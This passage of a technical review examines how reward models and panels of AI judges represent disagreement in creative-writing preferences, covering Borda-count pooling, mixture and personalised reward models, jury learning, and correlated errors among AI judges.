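To estimate $\alpha$, *Verbalized Sampling* compared answers that annotators had rated equally correct for the same prompt, and found that the annotators tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. This supports the idea, but the answers came from HelpSteer, a collection of general chat responses. Typical text is often easier to read, which matters more in an explanation than in a poem. Reddit's voters favored twists and surprising humor, so they may well have a weaker bias toward typical text, or none.

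Reward models can also favor particular habits of AI writing. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines one such habit in Mandarin, that of rejecting one description before giving another ("it was not fear, but hope"). The researchers had five reward models score original answers and edited versions that reversed the order of the two descriptions or kept only the second. The reward models preferred the original wording even where the rejected description was optional. Because these edits leave almost everything else in the text unchanged, they isolate the habit better than a benchmark of unrelated pairs can.

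### The taste of one population

A reward model may also learn a real standard of creative quality that only the people who supplied its training data hold. Poets and students who rated the same haiku, for example, used different standards.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found a similar divide over AI writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Leading AI models and writers who had, or were working towards, a master's degree in creative writing wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the lay readers' preferences were mixed. A reward model trained on the lay readers' choices would not have learned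 the experts' strong preference.

The divide between experts and lay readers depended on which texts they compared. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages too, and lay readers shifted in the same direction. So the expert standard involves more than a dislike of AI prose. A reward model that had learned to penalize signs of AI writing would have picked the wrong passages in this second comparison.

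Even within one population, the pooled result can differ greatly from individual members' preferences. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on AI models in an online arena. The average correlation between each voter's ranking and the pooled ranking was 0.04 when individual rankings were calculated with the Bradley-Terry model, and 0.43 with Elo, the rating system used in chess. This large difference suggests that individual rankings are unstable, perhaps because one person casts too few votes, so the 0.04 doesn't prove that voters share almost no preferences.

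### Did AI judges match marketing professionals?

In the Springboards study *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) tested whether AI judges could reproduce the preferences of advertising and marketing professionals, who chose between short ideas for 100 brands without a rubric. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same pairs. Each model judged every pair in both orders under three different sets of instructions, including one to reward surprise. If the verdicts for the two orders conflicted, the pair counted as a tie.

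The AI judges' rankings of the 16 AI models that wrote the ideas correlated with the professionals' rankings at between 0.04 and 0.63. The 27 correlations average 0.34. Agreement was generally highest for "wild ideas", where the prompt asked for something unconventional. The researchers conclude that AI judges shouldn't replace expert review.

That advice is reasonable on this evidence, but the low correlations don't show that the AI judges are bad at judging quality, because the professionals' votes barely separated the models. The professionals preferred the best model to the worst only about 61% of the time. The comparison with AI judges also used a separate ranking for each of the three kinds of prompt. If the 11,012 votes divided evenly, each model took part in about 460 comparisons per kind. With that many comparisons, sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 0.3 between the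 highest and lowest Bradley-Terry scores of sixteen equally good models, and the observed gap rarely exceeded 0.3. A second panel of professionals might not have matched the first very closely either.

The judges seem to have had preferences of their own. They often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, while professionals overall put it near the middle. Bhat and colleagues attribute this partly to instructions that rewarded clarity and structure. But professionals in the United States also favored o3, whereas those in Britain and Australia tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. If these national differences are more than noise, whether a judge looks biased could depend on which country's professionals it is compared with.

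The researchers also gave the models tasks adapted from standard psychological tests of creativity and had GPT-4o score the responses. The models' originality scores correlated with the professionals' ranking at 0.33 for finding new uses for everyday objects, 0.13 for imagining the consequences of strange premises, and 0.20 for short stories. With only 16 models, none of these correlations can be distinguished from zero. A model's originality on such tests therefore gives developers little reason to expect that advertising professionals would prefer its ideas.

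## Whether a reward model can represent people who disagree

An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices into one score. To see what it loses, suppose 60% of readers like plain prose and 40% like ornate prose. Nobody is perfectly consistent, so each reader picks a story in their preferred style 90% of the time. The chance that a randomly chosen reader picks the plain story is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

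A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices will score the plain story higher by $\log(0.58/0.42)$, or 0.32. If it were trained on each group separately, the gap would be $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20, in opposite directions for the two groups. The pooled scores therefore suggest a weak preference for plain prose, although every reader has a strong preference one way or the other. The pooled model predicts 58% of choices correctly, and a model given each reader's group would predict 90%.

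As with the six-to-four split, the pooled data would look the same if every reader wavered, picking the plain story 58% of the time. To tell a divided population from a wavering one, we need a dataset that records who made each choice and includes more than one choice per reader. Given two pairs of stories like these, 82% of readers in the divided population would pick the same style both times, compared with 51% in the wavering one.

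### Pooling works like an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the reader's identity. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks works by their Borda count, a scoring rule from elections. Here it is the probability that people prefer a work to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair.

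Suppose the ten readers who split over stories A and B also read story C. The six who chose A rank the stories A, B, C, and the four who chose B rank them B, C, A.

| Story | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.6 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.2 |

The reward model will rank B first, even though most readers prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. Without C in the dataset, it would have ranked A first. Adding a story that is nobody's favorite can therefore change which of two others gets the higher score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which applies voting theory to machine learning, lists this as a known failure of Borda counting.

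Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counting also gives voters a reason to lie. If A's six supporters pretended to like B least, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Paid annotators have little motive to do this, but writers who vote on a forum where their own stories compete might have one.

For creative work, a more serious problem is that Borda counting ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it amounts to scoring a work by the share of works each reader likes less, averaged across readers. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but greatly harms the minority.

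They also simulated items with values between 0 and 1. Everyone gets the same value from an item below 0.8. An item at 0.8 or above is worth double its value to half the population and nothing to the other half. An item at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than any uncontroversial item, but its Borda count is 0.5, the same as for an uncontroversial item worth only 0.4. Their reward model learned scores that closely followed the Borda count.

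The simulation supports the claim that a single score favors work few people dislike over work some people love, which Zhang and colleagues' results on contested pairs didn't show. But the result depends on the distribution of tastes, and in the simulation half the population got no value from the divisive items. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling people's judgements ranks items by their average value if disagreement is only noise and the noise has the same distribution for every item. The bias comes from differences in taste, so it should be greater for abstract paintings, where tastes differ more, than for faces.

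A better algorithm can't always fix the pooled ranking either. According to another of their proofs, no method can reliably recover the average value of each work from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer has to collect more information, such as ratings or the identity of each rater.

### Predicting a spread or adjusting the margin

The least demanding remedy is to predict a spread as well as an average. Zhang and colleagues' version learned from several annotators per pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues need only ordinary single choices. Their model gives each work an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and when someone prefers A to B the loss is

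$$L = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For the plain and ornate stories, the fraction has to be about 0.2, since $\Phi(0.2)$ is 0.58. An average difference of 0.2 with a combined spread of 1 fits, and so does a difference of 2 with a spread of 10. One pair can't separate the two. The model has to learn the spread from many comparisons, because a divisive story will lose to weak rivals and beat strong ones unusually often.

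The researchers tested this on chatbot data in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The model wasn't told which question each annotator had answered. It attributed 53% of the variation in value to the responses themselves, compared with 89% when trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when trained only on the harmlessness data. The lower percentage indicated that relevant information was missing, but the model predicted which response people found more helpful about as accurately as a standard reward model did (68.4% against 68.2%).

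A developer still has to decide how to use the predicted spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest scoring each response cautiously, by the bottom of its predicted range. When they did this with a related model that predicts a full distribution of values, it preferred a harmful response to a safe one in 13% of cases, down from 32%. A standard reward model did so in 25%. Caution is sensible for safety, but for stories it would penalize work that some readers love and others can't stand. A publisher looking for a cult novel might prefer to score by the top of the range.

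Another remedy keeps the single score but adjusts how far apart the scores must be:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)}}$$

The margin $m$ is large when annotators agree and close to zero when they split, so the developer needs several votes on each pair. Meta used a similar margin for Llama 2, but based it on how strongly annotators preferred a response. With a smaller margin, training pushes the scores of a contested pair apart less, so the model should be less overconfident about such pairs, but its ranking still always goes against the readers who prefer ornate prose.

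### Hidden groups and personal weights

A mixture model gives each hidden group its own scores. If group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of readers, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_k \pi_k \, \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_k(A) - r_k(B))}}$$

If the plain-prose group makes up 0.6 of readers and the other group 0.4, with reward gaps of 2.20 in opposite directions, the model correctly predicts that readers will choose the plain story 58% of the time. It can also adapt to a new reader, since someone who picks one plain story has a 93% chance of belonging to the plain-prose group. In this example, predicting that readers will repeat their first choice is right 82% of the time, up from 58% with no information about them.

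Real tastes don't divide neatly into groups. The developer has to decide how many groups to allow, and a small group may be merged into a larger one. The method also needs several choices that can be linked to the same reader. Some researchers replace the fixed groups with a continuous description of each user. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) mentions one such method, VPL, which treats a user's taste as a hidden variable and infers it from their choices.

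Personal weights make a stronger assumption and should need less data. All readers share the same features, such as humor, suspense and prose style, and differ only in how much they care about each:

$$r_u(x) = \lambda_{u1} f_1(x) + \lambda_{u2} f_2(x) + \dots$$

Here $f_1(x)$ is the story's score on the first feature and $\lambda_{u1}$ is the weight that reader $u$ gives it. With half a dozen features, the model has to learn only half a dozen numbers about each person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used this approach for images and reached about 90% accuracy on new pairs, better than any single feature. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers generated their choices with the same kind of weighted sum that the model uses. The result shows that a few choices are enough to recover the weights if people judge this way. If a reader cares about something that isn't among the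 features, or likes dark humor only in short stories, no set of weights will capture it.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, model every annotator separately and let the developer decide which of them to consult. The developer fills 12 seats by specifying characteristics, for instance six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate the new item and averages the predictions. It then repeats the draw many times and takes the median result:

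$$\text{verdict}(x) = \operatorname{median}_j \left( \frac{1}{12} \sum_{i \in J_j} \hat{s}_i(x) \right)$$

where $J_j$ is the $j$-th jury and $\hat{s}_i(x)$ is the predicted rating from juror $i$. Using the median limits the damage if the predictions are badly wrong for a few people.

The test used toxic comments, not creative work. About 17,000 annotators had each rated at least 20 comments from 0 to 4. On new comments, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given only the annotators' groups, such as their race, gender and politics, was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, and a developer who trained one model per demographic group would miss that part.

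For creative work, the jury seats could go to poets and students, whose average ratings of the same haiku barely correlated. But a jury can only include people whose judgements the model has already learned. Gordon and colleagues tested the model on new comments rated by annotators it had already learned from, so the 0.61 doesn't show how well it would predict a new annotator's ratings.

### Letting users state their criteria

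A developer can also skip the inference and ask people what they want. The score then becomes $r(x, c)$, where $c$ is a written criterion such as "prefer concise responses". This requires no past choices, but users have to know their own taste and be able to describe it.

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) built a ranking of AI models that changes with the user's criteria. They began with 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people choose between two AI responses to their own prompts. They kept creative and everyday prompts that don't depend on technical accuracy. Creative writing and literature was the largest topic, at 18%. Two annotators checked 50 of the comparisons and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of cases.

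Seven ordinary reward models matched between 60.0% and 68.7% of users' choices on average. Their scores varied far more, from 59.0% to 84.1%, on a standard benchmark that emphasizes correctness. Jia and colleagues note that people agree with each other on only about 70% to 80% of such preferences, so the best reward models may be fairly close to that limit.

They then had GPT-4o write reasons why someone might prefer either response in each pair. When they sorted these reasons into two clusters, the clusters were unrelated to which response had won. They conclude that people have no unified preferences on subjective prompts. This conclusion is too strong, because the ordinary reward models did better than chance without knowing anything about the user, so people must share some preferences. GPT-4o also wrote reasons for both sides of every pair, which would tend to hide a modest preference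 that most users share.

The researchers trained "customizable reward models" to pick the response that fits a given criterion. The four-billion-parameter version was right about 95% of the time, including on tests with missing or irrelevant criteria, compared with about 84% for GPT-4.1. These figures are not comparable with the 60% to 69% above, because GPT-4o had written each criterion after seeing both responses, to justify choosing one of them. On new topics, the customizable model scored 97.0% when the criterion supported the user's actual choice and 97.5% when it supported the opposite one. The model had learned to apply criteria very reliably, but the test gives no evidence that it could predict what a user would choose.

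Accuracy fell to about 71% when the researchers trained the model to score each response separately instead of processing both together, but developers usually need separate scores to rank a large batch of outputs. It is much harder to rate how detailed a story is on an absolute scale than to judge which of two stories is more detailed.

The criteria had a large effect on the rankings. Under an ordinary reward model, DeepSeek-R1 came first of 12 AI models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last. When the criterion was concision, they swapped places. When it was a "creative and inspiring narrative tone", Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. But concision is easy to put into words, and some tastes may not be. A reader who loves a particular novelist may not be able to explain why well enough for a reward model to find similar books.

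### Do personalised models work for new people?

A fair test of personalisation should use people who weren't in the training data, compare the personalised model with a good model of average taste, and measure how much work each new person has to do. *DesignPref* met only part of this standard, since every designer supplied 360 choices for a gain of under three percentage points. Two recent studies of AI-generated images come closer to meeting it.

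Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from around 200 people. Their model, PAMELA, learns a numerical description of each person in the training data. Once a new user has rated 15 images, the model finds the five most similar people in the training data and blends their descriptions. PIGReward, by Lee and colleagues, instead uses a language model that can read images. It writes an explanation for each of the user's past choices, derives personal criteria from these explanations and scores new images against the criteria. Lee and colleagues also built PIGBench, a test in which people ranked sets of four images.

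| Test | What each user provided | Best average model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | 15 ratings | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| PIGBench | 5 to 15 ranked sets of images | 67.9% | 84.9% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 8 examples | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| PIP | 5 examples | 51.7% | 77.8% |
| PASTA | 4 examples | 69.9% | 75.4% |

The last four rows are results for PIGReward. The personalised model wins every time, but its advantage varies from 2 to 26 percentage points.

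PAMELA's two-point gain over HPSv3, a model of average preferences, may have little to do with personalisation. The researchers trained PAMELA on images of this kind but used HPSv3 without further training. They also tried removing the personal descriptions from PAMELA, leaving only information such as age and gender. Across three datasets, this raised accuracy on new users from 70.6% to 71.9%, but lowered it from 73.1% to 71.2% for people already in the training data. So the model had learned something about the tastes of people in its training data, but inferring a new user's taste from 15 ratings made its predictions less accurate.

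Accuracy also fell from 66.3% with 15 ratings to 65.1% with 20 or 25, and with five it was slightly below that of HPSv3. More information about a person shouldn't make predictions worse, so some of these differences are probably noise. The 66.3% is the highest of 11 settings that the researchers compared on the test data, so it is likely to be a slight overestimate.

Maerten and colleagues also tested PAMELA on only the pairs where users had opposite preferences. A single score for all users can do no better than chance on these pairs, because for every user whose preference it predicts correctly, it gets another's wrong. PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for known users and 55.2% for new ones. This is the study's clearest evidence that a reward model can represent disagreement, though PAMELA still got many of these preferences wrong.

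PIGBench gives a much more encouraging result, but it is a small test. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of about 106 pairs, which would put the margin of error on the 84.9% at roughly seven points either way. A lead of 17 points is still unlikely to be chance. However, the researchers removed sets of images that seemed unlikely to divide people, so the benchmark favours personalised models more than everyday use would. On Pick-a-Pic, which other researchers built to record general preferences, the lead was only four points. On PIP, GPT-4o scored 76.2% when given the same examples of the user's taste, nearly as high as PIGReward, so most of the benefit there came from the examples rather than the special training.

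Personalised models for writing have had fewer tests of this kind. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports results for a reward model that reasons about a person's writing preferences from a few examples. The model scored 93.8% and 94.6% accuracy on two collections, CCAT and CMCC, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for an ordinary reward model, InternLM2-7B-Reward. But the names match collections that researchers use for identifying authors. If the preferred text is one in the person's own style, a model can score highly by recognising how that person writes, which is easier than predicting which stories they enjoy.

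*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), whose topics include arts and entertainment, tested reward models on unfamiliar users. Most personalised reward models rely on a permanent user ID or a long history, so the researchers had to adapt them to work from short profiles, which an AI model had summarised from past conversations in the training data. Any part of a reader's taste that the summary leaves out is lost.

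### Twenty-five opinions on every answer

Testing whether a model represents a whole population requires many people's opinions on the same work. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied responses to open-ended prompts of the kind people give chatbots, such as "write a metaphor about time". They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs of responses, or 31,250 judgements in total. People often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly across all the options, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other.

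Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores tracked people's ratings less well when responses were similar in quality, and when people disagreed about them. The researchers conclude that current reward models assume a single idea of quality. They worry that a reward model will give very different scores to responses that people find equally good on average, and so teach AI systems to prefer one of them for no good reason.

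Part of the drop, however, comes from how the subsets were chosen. When all the responses in a group are about equally good, correlations fall even if the scorer is just as accurate. The most divisive responses also tend to have similar average ratings, because ratings spread evenly from one to five average about three. The smallest of these groups, the top 2%, contains only about 15 responses. The study shows that reward models are less useful where people disagree, but it didn't test any pluralistic models, so it doesn't show how much of this a better model could fix.

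The title refers to a different finding, that AI models tend to give similar answers to open-ended prompts. Twenty-five models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the researchers saw two main clusters, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that the two clusters don't hold up under closer analysis, and that much of the measured similarity comes from the answers responding to the same prompt. They leave open whether the effect is real. The three results they re-examine all concern the variety of AI answers, so their criticism doesn't affect the human ratings.

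Those ratings would make a good test for the methods described above. With 25 votes per pair, researchers could check whether a model correctly predicts how the votes split, such as 60–40, as well as the winner.

### Whose judgement should count?

Even with a perfect model of every reader, a developer would still need a rule for choosing which story to produce when readers disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it. In ordinary reward modelling, that rule is roughly a Borda count among whoever happened to supply the data.

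Return to the readers of plain and ornate prose, and suppose a pluralistic model correctly predicts how much each group would enjoy three stories, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Story | Plain-prose readers (60%) | Ornate-prose readers (40%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Ornate | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Averaging selects the plain story, which produces the most total enjoyment if a 9 means the same in both groups. But if the proportions of the two groups were reversed, the ornate story would win, even though nobody's taste had changed. A dataset with ten poets and a hundred students will mostly reflect the students' taste, so a developer who wants the poets' standard has to give the poets' ratings more weight.

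Protecting the worst-off group means choosing the story whose lowest group score is highest, which is the compromise. This prevents a large group from overriding a small one, and the case for it is strong when the minority could suffer real harm, as in the college-admissions example. For fiction, it can lead to the bland result that critics of a single score fear. The compromise would win even if only 1% of readers liked ornate prose and the other 99% each lost four points of enjoyment. The rule is also sensitive to error, because with many small groups, the lowest predicted score may well belong to a group whose taste the model has got wrong.

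Steering to the user gives each reader the story they like best, so everyone gets a 9. This is the best outcome in the table, but it depends on knowing the reader's taste. If the system guesses the group correctly with probability $q$, average enjoyment is $9q + 2(1 - q)$, which exceeds the 6.2 from averaging only when $q$ is above 60%. PAMELA's accuracy on conflicting preferences was 61.4% for known users and 55.2% for new ones. If those rates applied here, steering would be slightly better than the plain story for known users and slightly worse for new ones.

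Maerten and colleagues also tested steering directly by using PAMELA to improve image prompts for six people from the training data. The participants preferred images tailored to them over images tailored to someone else, but the difference in ratings corresponds to a win rate of only about 54%. Steering can also keep readers within their existing tastes, since a model of past choices has little basis for recommending a kind of story they have never tried.

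Steering isn't possible when many people have to share one work, such as a magazine cover, a competition winner or a billboard advert. In these cases, Gordon and colleagues want developers to state whose judgements they are using. They asked moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments, and analyzed the juries of 16 of them. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original dataset's annotators, and the juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier on 14% of comments. The moderators had changed who had a say, rather than correcting the model's predictions of what individuals thought.

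Voting theory can clarify such decisions but doesn't settle them. It usually assumes a fixed list of candidates, whereas a writing model can produce an almost unlimited range of stories. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also notes that the model itself changes as developers collect more data. A jury that chose fairly among earlier stories may then have to judge stories unlike any it has seen.

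## Whether a panel of AI judges can stand in for a panel of people

Predicting how readers will split takes many judgements per story, and collecting them from people is slow and expensive. AI judges are cheap, so a developer might replace the ten readers of stories A and B with ten AI judges from different companies. The developer would hope that the judges make different mistakes, which cancel out in a vote, and that they disagree roughly as people do.

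A panel of AI judges can match the majority's choice without matching how much people disagree, or the reverse. If six in ten readers prefer story A and all ten judges choose it, the panel has found the majority's favorite, but its verdict doesn't show that four in ten readers prefer B. If four judges choose A and six choose B, the panel is as divided as the readers but picks the wrong story. A developer who only wants to rank stories needs the majority's favorite, while one who wants to know which stories divide people needs the split.

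The Marquis de Condorcet published the argument for voting in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority decision 90% of the time. But voting helps much less when judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### What correlated errors cost

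Suppose each judge's score for a story misses the average human score by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two judges correlate at $r$ on average. The average error of $m$ judges then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1 + (m-1)r\right)$$

The average error of $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

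$$n = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.4, this is 32 divided by 13.4, or about 2.4. The number can't exceed $1/r$, however many judges the developer adds.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

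The Spearman-Brown formula for human panels has the same denominator, but there a high correlation between raters is desirable because it suggests that they are responding to the same quality in the work. Here $r$ is the correlation between the judges' errors, or what remains of their scores after subtracting the human judgement. If two AI judges both overrate polished prose, they will agree closely, and the second will add very little.

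Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine AI judges from seven model families on three language-inference tasks with 1,000 items each. In two tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations of an event. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with the majority.

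On the first task, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The panel's majority matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. On the other two tasks, the panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges.

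The best single judge was about as accurate as the panel on the first task (71.8%) and more accurate on the others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). But a developer can't identify the best judge without human labels, and the nine judges' average accuracy on the first task was only 67.5%. Voting therefore protects against picking a poor judge.

### Comparing 32 judges with a hundred people

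Kohli's measure treats the human majority as the correct answer, so it applies only to finding the winner. If 60% of readers prefer story A, the measure counts a judge that picks B as wrong, although 40% of readers agree with that judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) instead compares the full distribution of an AI panel's verdicts with the distribution of people's verdicts.

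Their method starts with the share of people $h_k$ who gave each answer $k$ and the share of judges $p_k$ who gave it. The panel's error is the sum of the squared differences, averaged over all the items. A small random sample of people would also miss the true shares, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. The panel is worth as many human raters as it would take to produce the same error:

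$$\nu = \frac{\text{average of } \left(1 - \sum_k h_k^2\right)}{\text{average of } \sum_k (p_k - h_k)^2}$$

For the six-to-four split, the top line is $1 - 0.36 - 0.16$, or 0.48. On this one pair, three possible panels would be worth:

| Judges choosing A and B | Squared error | Worth in readers | Finds the majority's favorite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.32 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 5 and 5 | 0.02 | 24 | No, it ties |
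| 0 and 10 | 0.72 | 0.7 | No |

The evenly split panel does best because its shares are nearly right, which shows that a panel can meet that aim while failing to choose a story. The same panel would do badly on a pair that readers split 90 to 10, where it would be worth only about half a reader.

Li, Yu and Li tested 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the three kinds of inference task that Kohli used, with 1,000 items of each kind. They also tested a somewhat different panel of 32 judges on 1,000 online comments, each of which at least 50 people had labeled as toxic or not. The last column below gives the result of the effective-number formula for the judges' errors against the human majority.

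| Task | Worth in human raters | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.30 | 1.97 |
| The same question, on a second collection | 3.75 | 2.23 |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 3.44 | 2.00 |
| Is this comment toxic? | 1.49 | 1.68 |

Adding more judges like the existing ones would barely help. An unlimited panel of them would be worth 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 human raters on the inference tasks, and 32 judges already reach at least 94% of those values.

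Choosing the members more carefully helped more. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them, looking for the panel with the most varied errors among those more accurate than the original. In all eight cases (two panel sizes on four sets of items), the new panel also matched the spread of human answers better, and the number of human raters it was equivalent to rose by 11% to 33%. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy but made much the same errors as other members of the panel. Their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

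On the first inference task, the improved panel of five was worth about 2.5 human raters, slightly more than all 32 judges together. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers tested each panel on the items they had used to choose it. Measuring redundancy also requires many human labels per item, at least for a sample.

### What carries over to stories

None of these tasks involves creative work. The effective-number formula applies to any kind of judgement, but we have to measure the correlation separately for each kind. So we can't conclude that 32 AI judges are worth two or three readers of stories.

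There are reasons to expect a low figure, though. If a share $p$ of readers prefers story A and every judge picks A, the formula for $\nu$ simplifies to

$$\nu = \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

A panel whose members all vote the same way is worth nine readers when people split 90 to 10 on a pair, but only 1.5 when they split 60 to 40. Close splits seem to be common in creative work. Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often write similar answers to open-ended prompts, so AI models may also vote alike on stories. Toxicity, which depends more on opinion than the inference tasks do, had the lowest value of the four. However, the toxicity test used a different panel and selected its items differently, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

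### Ways to combine the verdicts

The winner can depend on the rule for combining the scores. Suppose three judges give story A scores of 5, 4 and 1 and story B scores of 4, 3 and 5. A wins a majority vote two to one, but B has the higher mean, 4.0 to 3.3, because the third judge's scores differ by four points and the others' by only one. If the developer decides that the third judge is unreliable and gives it a fifth of the weight of each other judge, A wins again, by 4.2 to 3.6.

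The third judge might be unreliable, or it might be the only one whose judgements resemble those of the four readers who prefer B. Reducing its influence makes sense when the goal is to find the winner, but it removes the disagreement that a developer would need to predict the split among readers.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates each judge's reliability without any human labels. The method assumes that every text has a hidden quality and that each judge's scores follow it more or less closely. It estimates the texts' quality and the judges' reliability together, gives more weight to judges whose scores follow the estimated quality closely, and corrects for judges that are lenient or strict. On news summaries, dialogue and translations, it tended to give more weight to judges that agreed better with people. But the hidden quality is effectively whatever the judges have in common. If most of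 them overrate polished prose, a judge that scores it correctly could get less weight as a result.

Other methods vary the weights from text to text, since a judge may be good at comedy and poor at long stories. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system called Jury-on-Demand from ten judges. For each judge, they trained a model to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic. The system picks the judges predicted to be most reliable for each new text and averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability. It needs expert labels for training, and what it learned in some subject areas transferred only partly to others.

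*JudgeMoE*, by Liu, James and colleagues (2026), also sets weights for each text, but it uses the probability each judge gives to every possible score. Two judges may both give a story a 4, although one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other gives substantial probability to 3 and 5. The system raises each judge's probabilities to the power of that judge's weight, multiplies the results across judges, and then calculates an expected score. If a heavily weighted judge gives a score almost no probability, that score's combined probability is therefore low.

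The table shows each system's rank correlation with human scores. The rows can't be compared directly because the texts, judges and type of correlation differ.

| System | Texts | Equal weights | Best single judge | With learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | News summaries | 0.52 | Not reported | 0.56 |
| Jury-on-Demand | Answers based on retrieved documents, scored for how well the documents support them | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
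| *JudgeMoE* | Average over ten test conditions, from summaries to translations | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Learned weights beat equal ones in all three rows, but the gain over the best single judge is less certain. For *JudgeMoE*, that gain could have been due to chance on the ten original conditions. When Liu and colleagues added six more conditions, the average gain was 0.04, and the system beat the best judge in 12 of the 16.

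Correlated errors help explain why the gains are modest. The errors of the six judges in *JudgeMoE* had an average correlation of 0.78, so together the judges were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Weighting the votes differently cannot correct an error that every judge makes. Kohli found that established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

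Making the panel more varied doesn't always help either. When Liu and colleagues added COMET, a specialized translation scorer, to a pool of three AI judges, the combined system's correlation with human scores fell from 0.25 to 0.16, although COMET alone reached 0.43. The researchers therefore recommend using human labels to decide whether to keep a new judge, drop it or use it alone.

These systems all aim to give each text one score close to the human score. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude disagreement between annotators from their work. Their results are evidence about whether a system can pick the text most people prefer, but not about whether it can predict how people's judgements divide.

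### A learned combiner and its 14 personas

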